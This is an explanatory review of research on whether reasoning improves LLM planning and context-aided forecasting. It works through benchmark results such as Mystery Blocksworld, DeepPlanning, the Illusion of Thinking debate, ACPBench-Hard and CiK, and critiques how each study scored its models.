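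With a chain of thought, GPT-4.1 solved 92% of the ordinary problems and 18% of the disguised ones, outscoring both distillations on each set. So a strong non-reasoning model can plan better than a weaker reasoning one. This result also makes it more likely that asking GPT-4.1 for only a plan lowered its score in the competition domains.

QwQ wrote about ten times as much as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, averaging 16,186 tokens on the disguised problems compared with 1,479. Sampling ten answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and choosing the most common one (self-consistency) would use similar computation, but would be unlikely to help on Mystery Blocksworld, where that model solved none of the 300 problems.

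To find out what QwQ gains from writing so much, Kharlapenko and colleagues measured its activations, the numbers that represent each word as the model processes it. Early in a chain of thought, the activations for "attack" mostly reflected the word's ordinary meaning. Over several thousand tokens, they became more similar to those for other disguised names of the same action, as if the model were learning what the word meant in this puzzle. The researchers then inserted activations from late in successful chains into the early part of new ones. Accuracy rose from about 33% to as much as 43%, which suggests that these changes help the model find a plan.

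QwQ's base model showed nearly the same changes when it processed the text that QwQ had written, so the ability to adapt to new word meanings existed before the reasoning training. Much of what the training added may be a tendency to write long enough to use that ability.

### Travel and shopping with thinking on and off

People rarely state planning requests as a list of formal rules. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could plan multi-day trips in China and fill an online shopping cart from requests in ordinary language. The models had to look up trains, opening hours, prices and coupons in a database, using up to 400 tool calls per task.

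Nine models attempted 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. The models ran both with and without thinking, four times per task. An itinerary counted as correct only if it met all of the user's requirements and passed 21 feasibility checks, including checks on travel times, opening hours and total cost. A shopping cart had to match the single best cart exactly. The table shows the percentage of completely correct plans without and with thinking.

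| Model | Travel, off → on | Shopping, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.4 → 35.0 | 8.6 → 54.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 → 22.7 | 45.8 → 45.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.8 → 13.8 | 24.7 → 43.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.1 → 7.6 | 33.3 → 43.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.0 → 2.7 | 5.9 → 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0 → 0.7 | 10.6 → 42.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.0 → 0.4 | 14.2 → 27.5 |
| Seed-1.8 (minimal → high effort) | 0.0 → 0.0 | 22.5 → 40.8 |
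| Qwen-Plus | 0.0 → 0.0 | 15.0 → 34.1 |

On the shopping tasks, thinking doubled the average score from 20% to 40% and helped every model except Claude Opus 4.5, which was already the best without it. On the travel tasks, four of the models scored below 1% with or without thinking, but the three that did best with thinking improved by 13 to 35 percentage points.

This is the strongest evidence that thinking itself improves planning, because it compares each model's results with thinking on and off. But the size of the gain depends on how well the company trained the model to work without thinking. GPT-5.2 was among the weakest models with thinking off and the best with it on, while Opus's results changed much less.

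Looking up more information doesn't explain Opus's improvement on travel, since its average number of tool calls fell slightly with thinking on, from 79.5 to 72.9. Even with thinking on, Opus often failed to fit the parts of a plan together. When Zhang and colleagues examined 140 of its failures in this mode, the most common errors concerned the plan as a whole, such as overlapping activities or a poor combination of products and coupons.

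The gain may not extend to every part of planning. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), thinking helped models judge single actions but did not help them judge whether a goal was reachable.

### Newer models and extra constraints

Some recent models solve nearly all the problems in the older tests. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% of Mystery Blocksworld problems without a planner. GPT-5.4 solved 33.3%, a lower share than o1-preview solved in 2024, though on a different sample. GPT-5.4 may have been doing little reasoning, but comparing two companies' models can't establish that.

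La Malfa and colleagues also used Natural Plan, a set of scheduling problems in plain language. Both models did fairly well at finding a time when everyone is free (GPT-5.4 scored 82.9% and Gemini 93.0%) and at arranging to meet friends across a city (85.3% and 84.4%). But on planning trips that had to follow direct flights between cities, GPT-5.4 scored 5.3% and Gemini 98.4%.

That last gap is hard to attribute to planning ability. GPT-5.4 scored only 3.3% even when it could use a planning program to find the route. Another language model graded the answers by comparing them with a reference solution, and La Malfa and colleagues warn that such grading is brittle. A problem with the answer format or the grading seems at least as likely an explanation.

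High scores on standard problems also don't guarantee good plans once someone adds conditions. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025), adding a one-sentence constraint roughly halved the performance of four reasoning models. *LexiCon* (2025) reports that reasoning models often found the shortest possible plan under a few constraints, but most of them found no valid plan for most problems with ten constraints.

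### Plans that involve quantities

In Blocksworld, a planner chooses from a short list of possible moves. Many practical plans also require choosing amounts, and no list can contain every possible amount. *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains* (Li and Kingsford, 2026) studies this kind of planning with LiquidWorld, a set of 189 problems about mixing liquids.

Suppose the goal is 5 litres of a mixture that is 40% alcohol, and the available bottles contain 70% and 20%. If $x$ is the amount from the stronger bottle, then

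$$0.7x + 0.2(5 - x) = 0.4 \times 5,$$

so $x = 2$, and the plan is to pour 2 litres from the stronger bottle and 3 from the weaker. Trying likely amounts could work here, but it becomes hopeless when several mixtures draw on the same bottles. In 53 of the problems, the liquids must also pass through an intermediate vessel whose contents the planner has to choose, and the equations are no longer linear.

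Li and Kingsford's remedy is a prompt that makes the model find the difference between the current state and the goal, calculate every missing amount before it acts, and write out the contents of all vessels after each step. They report that this can improve results for several model families. But their experiments compare prompts, so they don't measure the effect of reasoning training.

Step-by-step prompting also had an uncertain benefit in a test of five domains, including one with numerical limits on how much data servers can hold. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) described the tasks in plain language and checked the plans against PDDL definitions hidden from the models. Asking for step-by-step work raised success for three of four models by up to 20 percentage points, or eight of the 40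 solvable tasks, but none of the gains remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The clearest result against thinking comes from robot planning, where a plan includes positions as well as actions. A robot may have to fit five boxes on a small surface or move one box to reach another. In *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (Mendez-Mendez, 2025), language models proposed actions, positions or both, and a conventional system checked the proposals and reported any failures back to the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini each ran in a thinking and a direct version, and each version had 300 seconds per problem.

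The direct version did better than the thinking version, or was statistically indistinguishable from it, in 129 of 132 comparisons. Most failures were timeouts, so this doesn't show that thinking made individual proposals worse. A model that answers quickly can make several flawed proposals and use the checker's reports to revise them before a thinking model finishes its first. The result could be different with more time or no checker.

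### The cost of a plan

Even where reasoning models match planning programs, they use far more computation. On Blocksworld, o1-preview took 40 seconds per problem and cost $42.12 per 100 problems, about 65 times as much as GPT-4o. The planning program Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second on a personal computer, at almost no cost, and its answers are guaranteed to be correct.

Prices have changed since 2024, but the planners still need far less hardware. In the test by Corrêa and colleagues, they ran on one processor core and typically solved a task within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory. Disguising the names increased the computation further, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens.

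Before a planning program can be used, someone must describe the problem in PDDL, but language models can do this too. When La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write and correct the PDDL and used a planner to search for the plan, success on Mystery Blocksworld rose from 33.3% to 100%. Gemini 3 Flash already solved nearly every problem without the planner and improved almost not at all with it.

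## Which planning tasks does reasoning fail to improve?

Reasoning adds little to planning when a puzzle is easy enough to solve without it, or so long that the model makes a mistake either way. One study found that reasoning hardly helps models work out what can ever be reached from a given state. In household and office tasks, about a hundred lines of written rules can provide much of the same gain as reasoning.

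### Four puzzles of growing size

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models on four puzzles that get harder as pieces are added. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Each model could write up to 64,000 tokens and made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps red and blue checkers along a line with one empty space. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World is a version of Blocksworld with room for only three stacks.

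| Puzzle | Fewest moves | Accuracy of reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | $2^N-1$ for $N$ disks | Claude near 100% at 5 disks (31 moves); R1 18.2% at 8 disks (255 moves), near zero at 9 |
| Checker Jumping | $(N+1)^2-1$ for $N$ checkers of each colour | near zero at 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | 11 for 3 pairs | mostly near zero from 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | grows roughly in line with the number of blocks | R1 44.1% at 4 blocks, near zero at 30 |

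On small puzzles, the models without thinking were at least as accurate as those with it and wrote much less. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, both kinds of model scored near zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, small means roughly one to four disks, medium five to seven, and large eight or more. The paper plots accuracy as curves without stating the success rate at each size, so the gap between the two kinds of model is hard to quantify.

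The three ranges also appeared when both kinds of model used the same number of tokens. The non-thinking models made more attempts, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was right. This is a reasonable way to compare planners because a validator can pick out the valid plan. Extra attempts brought the non-thinking models level with the thinking ones on MATH-500 but not on medium-sized puzzles, so the advantage of thinking on those puzzles doesn't come only from using more computation.

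### Does the collapse show a fundamental limit?

Shojaee and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may face fundamental barriers. In their tests, the models began to write shorter chains of thought as puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, even with plenty of tokens left. Accuracy collapsed at about the same size when the prompt included a solution algorithm.

Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, offers a simpler explanation for the shorter chains in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. When he repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that solving it by hand would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then printed a wrong list of moves without working through them. A model that does this will write less on harder puzzles, but its shorter output is weak evidence of whether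 it could have solved them.

The result with the algorithm is strong evidence only for the Tower of Hanoi, where the prompt contained a full recipe, so the model's difficulty must have been in carrying it out. For Checker Jumping, the "algorithm" was a general search procedure that tries every possible move and backtracks when it gets stuck, so the model still had to find the solution.

Executing a long list of steps is a different skill from finding a plan, and reasoning helps with it up to a point. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps models can execute in a single turn. Models struggled to execute more than a few steps unless they used a chain of thought, which let them execute significantly more.

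A sudden collapse in accuracy can also come from a small, constant rate of mistakes on each move. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, it completes an $N$-disk puzzle with probability $p^{2^N-1}$. R1's 18.2% at eight disks corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.993, or about one mistake every 150 moves. The same $p$ would give an accuracy of 43% at seven disks, 3% at nine and 0.1% at ten.

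A steady error rate can't be the whole explanation, because it would put Claude's first mistake at about the same point with ten disks as with twelve. The first mistake came after move 100 with ten disks but before move 50 with twelve. Chan's observation fits better, because a model that stops working through the moves is likely to go wrong early.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), makes three objections. One is that long solutions exceed the models' output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the 4,095 moves of a twelve-disk puzzle but not for the 8,191 moves of a thirteen-disk one. Lawsen acknowledges that accuracy collapsed well before this limit and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write.

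A second objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. With a boat that holds three people, no solution exists for six or more pairs, yet the simulator counted every attempt as a failure. The third is that the test should have asked for a program instead of a list of moves. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the fifteen-disk Tower of Hanoi, they wrote one with "very high accuracy", using fewer than 5,000 tokens.

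Lawsen's test was very preliminary. The comment doesn't give the number of trials or the exact accuracy, and a footnote says the budget was too small for a proper sample. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Claude Opus wrote most of the comment, and Lawsen later said it was a joke and contained errors. A correct program is also limited evidence of planning ability, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. A model can write the solution from memory without being able to plan in an unfamiliar puzzle.

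However, the objection about impossible puzzles is correct. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped River Crossing with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than twelve disks. They say their main findings still hold because the models already failed River Crossing with three pairs. They also found that the first mistakes in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi typically came within the first 100 of about 1,000 moves. Running out of space therefore did not directly cause these mistakes, but a model that had stopped working carefully would also make mistakes early.

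*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the output-limit explanation more directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, then continuing from the position it had reached. In ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so long outputs can't explain all of the failures.

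The results for River Crossing were very different once every puzzle had a solution. With a boat for four, Gemini reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and about 200 crossings. These puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because two pairs can cross, send one pair back with the boat, and repeat this until everyone is across. Gemini had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. It had little difficulty with three pairs and a boat for two, the 11-move puzzle that the Apple study's models had mostly failed.

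The number of moves is a poor measure of how hard a plan is to find, and at least one of the reported collapses disappeared with a newer model. Later results are also evidence against a fixed limit on plan length. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, models without tools wrote several valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729. A model that averaged one mistake every 150 steps would complete a plan that long about once in 100,000 attempts. GPT-5's plan was for Miconic, a domain about carrying passengers in a lift. Much of that work is repetitive, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 could solve a large Tower of Hanoi. But it suggests that the Apple study measured limits of early-2025 models that newer models have since exceeded.

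None of these replies compared reasoning models with non-reasoning ones. They weaken the claim that reasoning must fail on long plans, but do not affect the finding that it does not help with very easy ones.

### Judging single actions and judging what can be reached

Reasoning may also help with some parts of planning and not others. Huang and colleagues examined this in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* using ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 questions about planning problems in 13 domains. There are 130 questions of each of eight kinds:

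- list every action that is possible now
- give the effects of an action
- find the first invalid step in a plan
- choose a good next action
- remove unnecessary steps from a plan
- determine which facts can ever become true
- find an action that can never become possible
- name a landmark, a fact that every successful plan must make true at some point

The researchers tested models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with up to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered directly with thinking off, then with thinking on. In a third condition, thinking was on and the models could also keep notes in files, such as lists of visited states and dead ends. On a sample of 800 questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 47.8% with thinking off, 62.0% with thinking on and 53.6% with both thinking and notes.

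To find out what had improved, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Their preferred formula gives each model two abilities, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and each question two difficulties, $b_1$ and $b_2$:

$$p = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\cdot\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

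Here $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a number between 0 and 1, which is 0.5 when they are equal. The formula multiplies the two terms, so a model needs both abilities to succeed.

Suppose $\theta_1$ is 2 points above $b_1$ and $\theta_2$ is 2 points below $b_2$. The terms are then 0.88 and 0.12, and the model succeeds about 10% of the time. Raising $\theta_1$ by another 2 points increases its term to 0.98, but success only rises to 12%. Raising the second term from 0.12 to 0.88 instead would increase success to 78%.

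Huang and colleagues call $\theta_1$ operational reasoning because it matters most for questions about single actions, their effects and whether a plan's steps are valid. They call $\theta_2$ structural enumeration because it matters most for questions about landmarks and what can be reached. Thinking raised operational reasoning by an estimated 1.81 points, which lifted its term from 0.50 to 0.86, but structural enumeration fell slightly, by 0.39. Larger models also had much better operational reasoning than smaller ones but almost the same structural enumeration.

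Showing that a goal can't be reached is harder than showing that it can, because the model must rule out every route instead of finding just one. This may also explain why o1-preview failed to recognise most unsolvable Blocksworld problems.

These abilities are estimates, though, and depend on the formula. Every reachability question also requires some operational reasoning, so a model can get more of them right without improving at structural enumeration. The finding therefore doesn't mean that thinking leaves scores on these questions unchanged.

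### Does the model know more than it writes?

A model might compute the right answer internally but fail to output it. To test this, researchers showed Qwen3.5 models candidate answers and asked whether each was valid. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts validity from the model's internal activations. The probe was right 66% of the time on average, while the models' stated answers were right 50% of the time.

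The gap was largest for questions about the effects of an action, where the probe reached 88%. This suggests that the models often had the relevant information but didn't use it in their answers. On landmarks and on actions that can never become possible, the probe reached only about 58%, so a longer chain of thought had less information to draw on.

The comparison favours the probe, because it learned from examples with known answers and the models did not. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. The results suggest where the information is missing, but they don't prove that a model "knows" an answer.

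In another experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete, computer-generated list of what can be reached. Its accuracy on questions about which facts can become true rose from 56.9% to 70.0%, or 17 more correct answers out of 130. Irrelevant text had no effect, and a false list sharply reduced accuracy. When the model had to write its own program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program described the problem incorrectly or missed some states.

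Huang and colleagues conclude that the model can use such a list but can't reliably produce one. The evidence comes almost entirely from one kind of question. The list barely changed accuracy on landmarks (53.8% without it and 52.3% with it) and raised it only from 6.9% to 10.0% on actions that can never become possible. Having the model analyse its failures and try again instead raised accuracy on landmarks to 65.4%. This method also raised the estimate of structural enumeration, so extra work by the model can sometimes help there.

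### Few models, many parameters

The case for two separate abilities is weaker than the paper suggests, because the researchers chose a formula with 2,178 parameters using only 27 "test-takers" (nine language models in three conditions each). Educational studies normally use far more test-takers.

Huang and colleagues used the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) to choose between a formula with one ability and a formula with two. Both criteria combine a measure of fit with a penalty for the number of parameters. For $k$ parameters and a sample size of $n$, the penalty is $2k$ in AIC and $k \ln n$ in BIC. Lower scores are better, and the formula with two abilities scored lower on both.

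However, the published BIC values imply that $n$ was 9, apparently the number of language models. If $n$ were 27, the number of test-takers, BIC would be about 22,660 for one ability and 23,800 for two, so it would favour one. AIC doesn't depend on $n$ and still favours two. A test on answers left out of the fitting also favours two, but only slightly. The formula with two abilities predicted 86.1% of those answers correctly, compared with 84.7% for the formula with one. The study also included no large commercial reasoning models, which may be better at working out what can be reached.

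### Written rules instead of reasoning

Even where reasoning helps, a cheaper method may work as well. In *Reason Wide, Not Deep*, Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning with short written rules on four benchmarks. In ALFWorld, the model does household tasks in a text-based world, and in SpreadsheetBench-Verified, it edits real spreadsheets. In the telecom and retail parts of τ²-bench, it acts as a customer-service agent, talking to a simulated customer and using the company's tools.

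The researchers first ran the model without reasoning on 35 to 50 practice tasks. Claude Code, a programming agent, then read the records of these attempts, looked for common mistakes and wrote the rules, which were 40 to 130 lines of advice. The researchers added the rules to the model's prompt and tested the model on new tasks, still without reasoning. Writing the rules cost at most about $2.50 per benchmark.

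The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4-mini: off | On | Off, with rules | Qwen3.6-27B: off | On | Off, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 56.7 | 71.3 | 78.7 | 82.7 | 77.3 | 98.0 |
| SpreadsheetBench-Verified | 44.7 | 61.3 | 56.0 | 64.0 | 56.0 | 67.3 |
| τ²-bench telecom | 19.2 | 45.0 | 33.3 | 88.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
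| τ²-bench retail | 32.5 | 35.0 | 40.8 | 60.0 | 63.3 | 55.8 |

Reasoning improved GPT-5.4-mini's results by 2.5 to 25.8 percentage points. The rules recovered 55% of this gain on telecom, 68% on spreadsheets and more than 100% on the other two tasks. The retail figure means little because reasoning added only three successes in 120 attempts there. Reasoning lowered Qwen3.6-27B's scores on ALFWorld and spreadsheets, while the rules raised them.

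The rules are simple. One ALFWorld task was to put a cool tomato in the microwave. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini put the tomato in uncooled, then looked around twenty times until it ran out of steps. The rules included an explanation that words like "cool" and "clean" call for an action, and with them the model cooled the tomato in the fridge first. In the retail tasks, the most common mistake was trying to look up a customer's account before the customer had given an email address.

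This suggests that in such tasks the model uses reasoning partly to work out the same general procedure each time. It could carry out the steps without reasoning, but didn't always identify them as necessary. However, the comparison doesn't prove that reasoning and rules provide the same help. The rules came from another model that had seen dozens of earlier attempts, so they gave GPT-5.4-mini information it didn't have when it reasoned by itself.

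When Claude Code also had records of attempts with reasoning, the rules it wrote for spreadsheets led to a score of 46.0% instead of 56.0%. Singh and colleagues produced each set of rules only once, so they can't tell whether the extra records or chance caused the difference.

Rules worked less well for GPT-5.4-mini when each task needed its own solution. In telecom, where the right action depends on the customer's line, their plan and what they have just changed, reasoning stayed 11.7 points ahead.

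## Why can a model explain a change correctly and still forecast it badly?

An explanation can be correct without containing everything a forecast needs. A model may explain that a heatwave will raise electricity use fivefold, but to forecast the rise it must also estimate normal use, pick the right hours and multiply. Even large models sometimes fail at this, although part of the measured gap between explaining and forecasting comes from the scoring method. Results from a second benchmark suggest the opposite weakness in some models, which can follow good reasoning but rarely write it themselves.

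### Forecasts that need the text

Most of the evidence comes from CiK, a benchmark that Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Context is Key*. Each of its 71 tasks pairs a number series with a text that a forecaster needs. The researchers wrote the texts by hand, and in about 95% of ratings, human raters agreed that the text would improve the forecast.

One task is to forecast a city's electricity consumption. According to the text, a heatwave began at 18:00 on 9 October 2012, lasted about three hours and raised consumption to about five times its usual level. If usual consumption at that hour is 10 kW, a good forecast is about 50 kW at 18:00, 19:00 and 20:00, followed by a return to normal. The past values contain no sign of the spike, which the researchers created by altering real data to match the text.

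With other texts, the forecaster has to ignore a pattern in the past data. In one, regular maintenance has repeatedly closed a cash machine for a week, but there will be no more maintenance. The forecast should therefore leave out the closures, even though they are the most obvious pattern in the series.

CiK's score, the region-of-interest CRPS (RCRPS), gives extra weight to the period that the text affects:

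$$\text{RCRPS} = \alpha\left[\frac{1}{2|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\text{CRPS}_i + \frac{1}{2|\neg I|}\sum_{i \notin I}\text{CRPS}_i + \beta V\right]$$

Here $I$ is the set of affected time steps, $\neg I$ is the set of others, and $V$ is a penalty for breaking limits stated in the text, with $\beta$ set to 10. The factor $\alpha$ makes tasks with different units comparable. If the heatwave affects 3 of 24 hours, each of those hours counts seven times as much as any other. Lower scores are better.

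### Scoring the explanation and the forecast separately

A bad score could mean either that the model misunderstood the text or that it failed to act on it. To separate the two, *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (Ashok, Williams and colleagues, 2025) had models explain how the text should affect the forecast before forecasting, on about 20 CiK tasks in which the text affects only part of the period. A forecast counted as improved if its CRPS in the affected part was at least 50% lower than that of the same model's forecast without the text.

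In the 2025 version of the paper, GPT-4.1 judged each explanation by comparing it with a reference that the researchers had checked. The paper tested only ordinary instruction-tuned models. The last column is calculated from the published shares.

| Model | Correct explanation | Correct, forecast improved | Correct, forecast not improved | Correct explanations that didn't help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
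| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.9% | 16.7% | 22.2% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.7% | 0.0% | 46.7% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2% | 36.8% | 47.4% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.0% | 75.0% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94.7% | 68.4% | 26.3% | 28% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 78.9% | 21.1% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.7% | 73.7% | 21.1% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 90.0% | 70.0% | 20.0% | 22% |

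Models with 14 billion parameters or more explained at least 90% of the tasks correctly, but more than a fifth of their correct explanations led to no real improvement. This execution gap didn't shrink as models grew beyond that size. There were so few tasks, though, that the gap amounts to only four or five per model.

A later version of the paper adds commercial models and has GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the explanations. Their majority verdict matched that of human reviewers on 59 of 60 sampled explanations. Models above 14 billion parameters explained about 85% of tasks correctly, while those below 7 billion explained 15–45% correctly. In the earlier version, Ashok and colleagues had concluded that small models often reason correctly but don't apply their reasoning. In the later one, they concluded that small models mostly fail at the explanation.

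The change probably reflects stricter judging. About a third of the rejected explanations left out a quantity, for example by describing consumption as "significantly higher" instead of four times higher. A lenient judge would accept such an explanation and attribute the poor forecast to execution.

The gap persisted in the strongest models. They explained the effect and also improved the forecast on about 75% of tasks when a 30% improvement was enough, and on about 50% when the threshold was 80%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained the effect correctly but failed to improve the forecast enough on 10–35% of tasks, depending on the threshold.

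### How much of the gap comes from the scoring?

The 50% threshold compares each model with itself, so a model can fail it while forecasting fairly well. Adding the text reduced Qwen2.5-3B's average error in the affected periods from 0.280 to 0.269 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 0.520 to 0.285. With the text, the 3B model was slightly more accurate than the 7B model, yet none of its forecasts counted as improved, compared with 42% of the 7B model's. The 3B model's forecasts without the text may have been more spread out, which lowers the CRPS when something unexpected happens.

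Some correct explanations also leave out the size of the effect, which a forecast requires. Two of the tasks concern motorway traffic on 4 July, and the reference explanation says only that the holiday will make traffic lower than usual. Suppose the usual value is 100 and the true value is 80. A forecast of 100 is wrong by 20, so an improved forecast has to fall between 70 and 90. A model that predicts 95 has explained the effect correctly but still fails, because it lacks a good estimate of how much the holiday reduces traffic. This is different from failing to apply its own reasoning. These two tasks could account for half of a large model's four failures.

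### Are the models misreading the past values?

A model that misjudges normal consumption will also misforecast consumption during a heatwave, even if it multiplies correctly. Ashok and colleagues argue that misjudging normal consumption isn't the main problem, because the models produce reasonable forecasts when they have no text to apply.

The best check of this argument is how well the models forecast the hours that the text doesn't affect, in tasks where it affects only some hours. Without the text, the large Qwen and Llama models had errors of 0.141–0.155 on those hours, compared with 0.159 for ARIMA, a classical statistical method, and 0.115 for the foundation model Chronos-Large. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better than Chronos-Large, with errors of 0.097–0.109. These results support the argument well for the commercial models and fairly well for Qwen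 and Llama.

Scores over all of CiK look worse. Llama-3.1-405B had an error of 0.686 without the text, against 0.636 for ARIMA. Williams and colleagues also found that this model and GPT-4o forecast poorly when given only numbers. But these averages include tasks in which the text determines the whole forecast, so they are a poor measure of how well a model uses past values.

Averages can also hide problems in the few tasks that account for the gap. In the cash-machine task, a model has to use the text to decide which past values are normal, so a model that forecasts well without the text may still misread the history when the text is included. Of the rejected explanations, 28% were rejected because they missed this step.

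Adding the text can also worsen the forecast for hours that the event doesn't affect. In those hours, it raised Llama-3.3-70B's error from 0.147 to 0.182, and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.102 to 0.150. The models may have applied the event to the wrong hours. *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting* (2026) acknowledges that its own forecaster can fail to match a phrase such as "the first two days" to the exact steps of the forecast.

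### What the remedies gain

Asking a model for an explanation doesn't by itself improve its forecast. Llama-3.1-405B had an overall error of 0.173 without an explanation and 0.175 with one. For GPT-5.2, the error was 0.271 without and 0.272 with. The result may depend on the model, since *TSFM Meets LLM* (2026) reports that a short reasoning prompt helped Qwen3-4B on CiK.

Ashok and colleagues tried three other methods. In the first, a numerical model makes a forecast and the language model corrects it using the text. They tested six variants, combining three numerical models with two ways of correcting their forecasts. The table shows the RCRPS over all of CiK for some of the models.

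| Model | Direct forecast | Best correction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.543 | 0.315 | −42% |
| GPT-4o | 0.317 | 0.184 | −42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.271 | 0.167 | −38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.114 | 0.110 | −4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.108 | 0.110 | +2% |

Correction beat direct forecasting for 13 of 17 models, although choosing the best of six variants after seeing the scores exaggerates the gain. Much of the improvement in small models comes from the numerical forecast. Llama-3-8B went from 0.543 with direct forecasting to 0.315 at best, when it corrected forecasts from the foundation model Lag-Llama. Lag-Llama scored 0.382 without any correction, which accounts for about 70% of that improvement.

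Correction also does little to close the execution gap in large models. In the periods the text affects, GPT-5.2's best error stayed at 0.104 and Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 0.105 to 0.126. GPT-5.2's large overall gain must therefore come mainly from tasks where the text affects the whole forecast. Small models did improve in the affected periods, with Qwen2.5-7B's error falling from 0.285 to 0.125.

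The second method adds one solved example of the same kind of task to the prompt. It helped 14 of 16 models, reducing the error by 48% for GPT-4o and 25% for Llama-3.1-405B. The error fell by only 4–7% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and not at all for Claude. The example shows how this type of text changes a series, but a forecaster facing a new kind of event wouldn't have such an example. The gains were again largest in tasks where the text affects the whole forecast. In tasks where it affects only part, Qwen2.5-72B's error in that part rose slightly, from 0.115 to 0.125.

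The third method saves computation but doesn't make any model better at using text. A small model rates each task's difficulty, and the hardest tasks go to Llama-3.1-405B. Sending 20% of the tasks to the larger model reduced the error of a system built around Qwen2.5-0.5B from 0.592 to 0.316.

A more direct remedy is to let a program do the arithmetic. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026) tests an agent that calculates the values implied by the text, edits an existing forecast and checks the result. Its forecasts matched the stated effects more closely than those of any other method, but the edits sometimes removed realistic short-term variation. Matching the stated effects is also useful only if they are correct. In TimesX, revising forecasts with a program worked best on CiK and poorly on real news.

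### Supplying the reasoning

*TFRBench* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) gives models reasoning prepared for them by a group of agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benchmark covers ten datasets on energy, sales, web and cloud use, transport and share prices. The agents search for relevant events, write several chains of reasoning and turn each into a forecast. Another agent checks whether the numbers follow from the text. If the best forecast doesn't beat a seasonal naive method, the agents get feedback and try again, for up to three rounds.

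Forecasts made with this reasoning beat the naive method in 56.6% of cases on average, compared with 40.2% for direct forecasts. For solar power, the share rose from 30.7% to 70.4%.

This comparison strongly favours the supplied reasoning. The benchmark keeps only reasoning that led to a better forecast than the naive one. According to the published counts, it kept 193 of 274 solar cases (70.4%), and it kept 56.6% on average across the ten datasets. These percentages exactly match the reported success rates, so a "success" apparently means that the best of several attempts, chosen with knowledge of the true values, beat the naive method. The direct forecasts seem to have had one attempt each. If attempts were independent, a method that succeeds 40.2% of the time would succeed at least once in two attempts 64% of the time.

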